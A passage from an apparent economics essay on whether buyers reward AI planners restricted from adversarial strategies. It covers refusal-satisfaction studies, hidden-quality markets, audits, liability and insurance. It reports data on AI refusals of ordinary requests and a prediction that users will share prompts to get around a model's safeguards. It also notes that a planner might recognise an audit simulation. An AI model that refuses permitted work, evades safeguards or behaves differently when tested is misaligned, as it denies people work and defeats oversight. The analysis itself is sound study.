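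None of these features limits what the AI can do, but the first is relevant to how a developer restricts it. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, notes that Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, even where it had earlier agreed to keep nothing, and logs all human access to the data. The monitoring that makes an unrestricted model safer to sell can therefore expose customers to what Zou's participants would pay most to avoid. If a restricted planner needed less monitoring, its developer could sell it partly on privacy.

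Zou also found that more than 80 percent of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they typed. Trust clearly doesn't decide most purchases by itself. Among people who ranked both products, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users and Claude for only 7 percent.

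Official business surveys are less informative about the choice between planners, because they mostly concern whether to use AI at all. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned one such survey, *AI Adoption Research*. Technopolis Group, one of the contractors, reports that the main barriers were having no identified need for AI and lacking the skills to use it. Firms also frequently mentioned ethical concerns, high costs and unclear regulation. The Next Web (2026) similarly interprets figures from the Office for National Statistics as evidence that fear is not the main obstacle. Safer design might reassure some of these firms, but it won't persuade a company to buy a planner it has no use for.

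None of these studies offered buyers the same planner with and without a restriction, so they provide no direct estimate of the trust premium.

### How users react to refusals

People seem to dislike restrictions when they compare actual answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons that users had voted on at Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). It separated ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacked the ability or information to answer.

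| Response | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | not given |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users evidently mind being told "I won't" more than "I can't". A planner that doesn't search adversarial strategies is closer to "I can't", so it might annoy its users less than a filter does. Pasch also found that people judged refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

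These votes may partly reflect how politely the chatbot replied. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that the way a chatbot responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in users' judgements of whether its behaviour was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. The result for intent is slightly at odds with Pasch's result for sensitive requests, although a user can ask about a sensitive topic without meaning any harm.

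Votes don't show whether people leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public records of conversations with 15 models to study what users did after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer an almost identical request from another. If users who are refused are less likely to send another message than those who get an answer, the refusal is probably the reason.

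Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for what users requested greatly changed the results. With Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than other users, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who make risky requests often leave early even when they get an answer, so counting all their departures as displacement would greatly exaggerate the effect of restrictions.

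The effect also depended on who was using the model. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced the chance of continuing the conversation by 7.6 percentage points among general users and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev measured only whether the conversation continued, not whether anyone cancelled a subscription, and users who stopped after a refusal may have returned later.

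People may even prefer a false answer to a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Seeing refusals did not significantly change how satisfied participants were with genuine answers.

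Buyers may not reward the safer design. A restricted planner that gives users a weaker plan without telling them might please them more than a filter that openly refuses, so satisfaction is a poor guide to how well either system serves them.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LM Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still held larger shares because their answers were better. The weaker open-source models competed successfully for risky requests. Similarly, in the invented market of offices and security firms, the restricted supplier kept most of the work but lost much of the adversarial part. Kireyev and Vitorino also found that making every model refuse the same requests could increase the proprietary models' share, because open-source models would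 lose their advantage on risky requests.

Their shares come from votes rather than sales, but real users do divide their work among assistants. In Zou's survey, about 43 percent of respondents deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding work, though its overall share was small. When one assistant refuses a request, buyers who already have two can send it to the other and keep using both.

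### A person in a chat and a firm with a network

A person whose chatbot refuses a request is inconvenienced immediately, but will probably never hear about it if the same chatbot helps a stranger commit a crime. A firm that lets an agent work on its network also loses time when the agent refuses, but if the agent goes too far, the firm may have to pay for repairs and lawyers and may lose contracts.

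Suppose an unrestricted planner has a 3 percent chance each year of doing something outside its instructions that costs the general office 200, twice the yearly value of its planning. If a restriction reduces the chance to 1 percent, it saves the office an average of 0.02 × 200 = 4 a year. This would account for the whole trust premium in the earlier example and exceed the 3 that the office loses to a broad restriction. The security firm loses 42 to a broad restriction, so with the same reduction in risk, an incident would have to cost it 2,100 for the restriction to pay for itself. The premium is smaller for any buyer that expects others to bear most of the damage.

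Even within one firm, the person who signs the contract and the people who use the product may want different things. Forrester describes Fable's safeguards as a control that a customer depends on but doesn't operate, and advises firms to demand precise disclosure of a supplier's models, data flows and guardrails. It also predicts that the first document most security teams share about Fable will be a list of prompts for getting around its fallbacks. Forrester sells advice to these firms, so it benefits somewhat from making the purchase look complicated, but the conflict it describes is plausible. A chief executive worries that an agent will enter someone else's system, while an analyst may miss a deadline if the filter stops a harmless job.

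Chatbot Arena voters have more in common with the analyst than with the firm, so their votes probably exaggerate how much firms object to restrictions when choosing an agent for their own networks. The analyst may still persuade the firm to change supplier, or may quietly run an open-weight model instead.

### A restriction that buyers cannot see

A firm that wants a restricted planner still has to recognise one. Two planners can produce the same delivery schedules for years even though only one excludes adversarial strategies from its search. Economists call this a market with hidden quality, and the classic example is used cars. Sellers know which cars are faulty but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

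The same could happen to planners. Suppose a narrow restriction removes no useful capability and is worth 4 a year to a buyer, but designing and maintaining it costs the developer 3 a year per customer. If buyers could see the restriction, an honest developer could charge between 3 and 4 extra and both sides would gain. If buyers can't see it and only half of the planners sold as restricted really are, a buyer should pay at most 2 extra. The honest developer then loses at least 1 on every customer, while a dishonest one collects up to 2 for a restriction it never built. As honest developers stop selling restrictions, buyers have less reason to believe the remaining claims. In this example, an honest developer can cover its costs only if at least three-quarters of the claims are true.

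Buyers would not learn much about a planner's safety from using it. Zou found that 76 percent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Use may build trust, or people who already trust Claude may be more likely to use it. But people mainly learn from everyday use whether an assistant is helpful, not whether it will do something disastrous once in 30 years. With the odds from the office example, a restricted planner has a 95 percent chance of going five years without an incident and an unrestricted one has an 86 percent chance, so a clean record is very weak evidence that a planner is safe.

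A broad restriction is somewhat easier for buyers to notice than a narrow one. They can ask the planner to attack a practice network and watch it fail, though an output filter could produce the same failure. A narrow restriction takes less capability away from buyers, but it gives no such sign, so it is harder for them to verify.

Certification could help if buyers were willing to pay for it. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an online experiment with 610 people in a simulated shop that offered AI personalisation. Participants had real incentives to state honestly how much they would pay for a label revealing whether future AI systems had data security problems. The average offer was close to or above the theoretical optimum. This suggests that proof of safety need not put honest developers at a disadvantage. However, the label concerned participants' own data and was never wrong.

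An auditor of planners would make mistakes. Suppose half of the developers applying for a certificate are honest, and the audit adds 0.5 to their yearly cost per customer, so they need to charge at least 3.5 extra. If the auditor passes all the honest developers and catches 90 percent of the dishonest ones, about 91 percent of certified planners are restricted. Buyers should then pay up to 3.64 extra, just enough for honest developers to stay in business. If the auditor catches only half the dishonest developers, a third of the certificates are false, and buyers should pay no more than 2.67 extra. An auditor who relied on simulations would face AISI's problem that a planner might recognise the test. Illinois's future audits will help only if developers commit in their safety plans to how their planners search.

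Liability gives developers a reason to restrict planners even if buyers can't see the difference. If the developer had to pay the full 200 for every incident, a restriction would reduce its expected payments from 6 to 2 a year per customer, saving 4 at a cost of 3. If the developer had to pay only half of the damage, the restriction would save 2 at the same cost, so the developer would do better to leave the planner unrestricted.

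Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that developers may spend too little on safety even when buyers can see the quality of what they're buying. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of the model's mistakes. They know how much the developer has spent on safety before they negotiate its fee, but the fee doesn't fully reward the developer for how much that spending benefits them, so the developer may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. This matters for restricted planners because a travel agency can train its chatbot further but can't rebuild the search inside it.

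In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy finds that making the developer liable changes little, plausibly because the two sides can adjust the fee to reflect who pays for accidents. This would be harder if the firms couldn't see how safe the AI model was, so liability may be more useful for hidden restrictions than it is in Tsoy's model. Tsoy also assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis can't show whether buyers would accept the loss of capability from a broad restriction.

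Insurers might be able to detect a difference in risk that a single buyer cannot. At the odds used here, an insurer covering 1,000 offices would expect about 30 claims a year if all used unrestricted planners and about 10 if all used restricted ones. It could then offer lower premiums for the restricted design, and buyers would benefit from choosing it without having to inspect it. But this depends on incidents being fairly independent. If the same planner failed at thousands of firms in one week, the insurer might be unable to pay. Developers also release new models every few months, so by the time an insurer had enough claims to judge a planner, its customers might already be using the next one.
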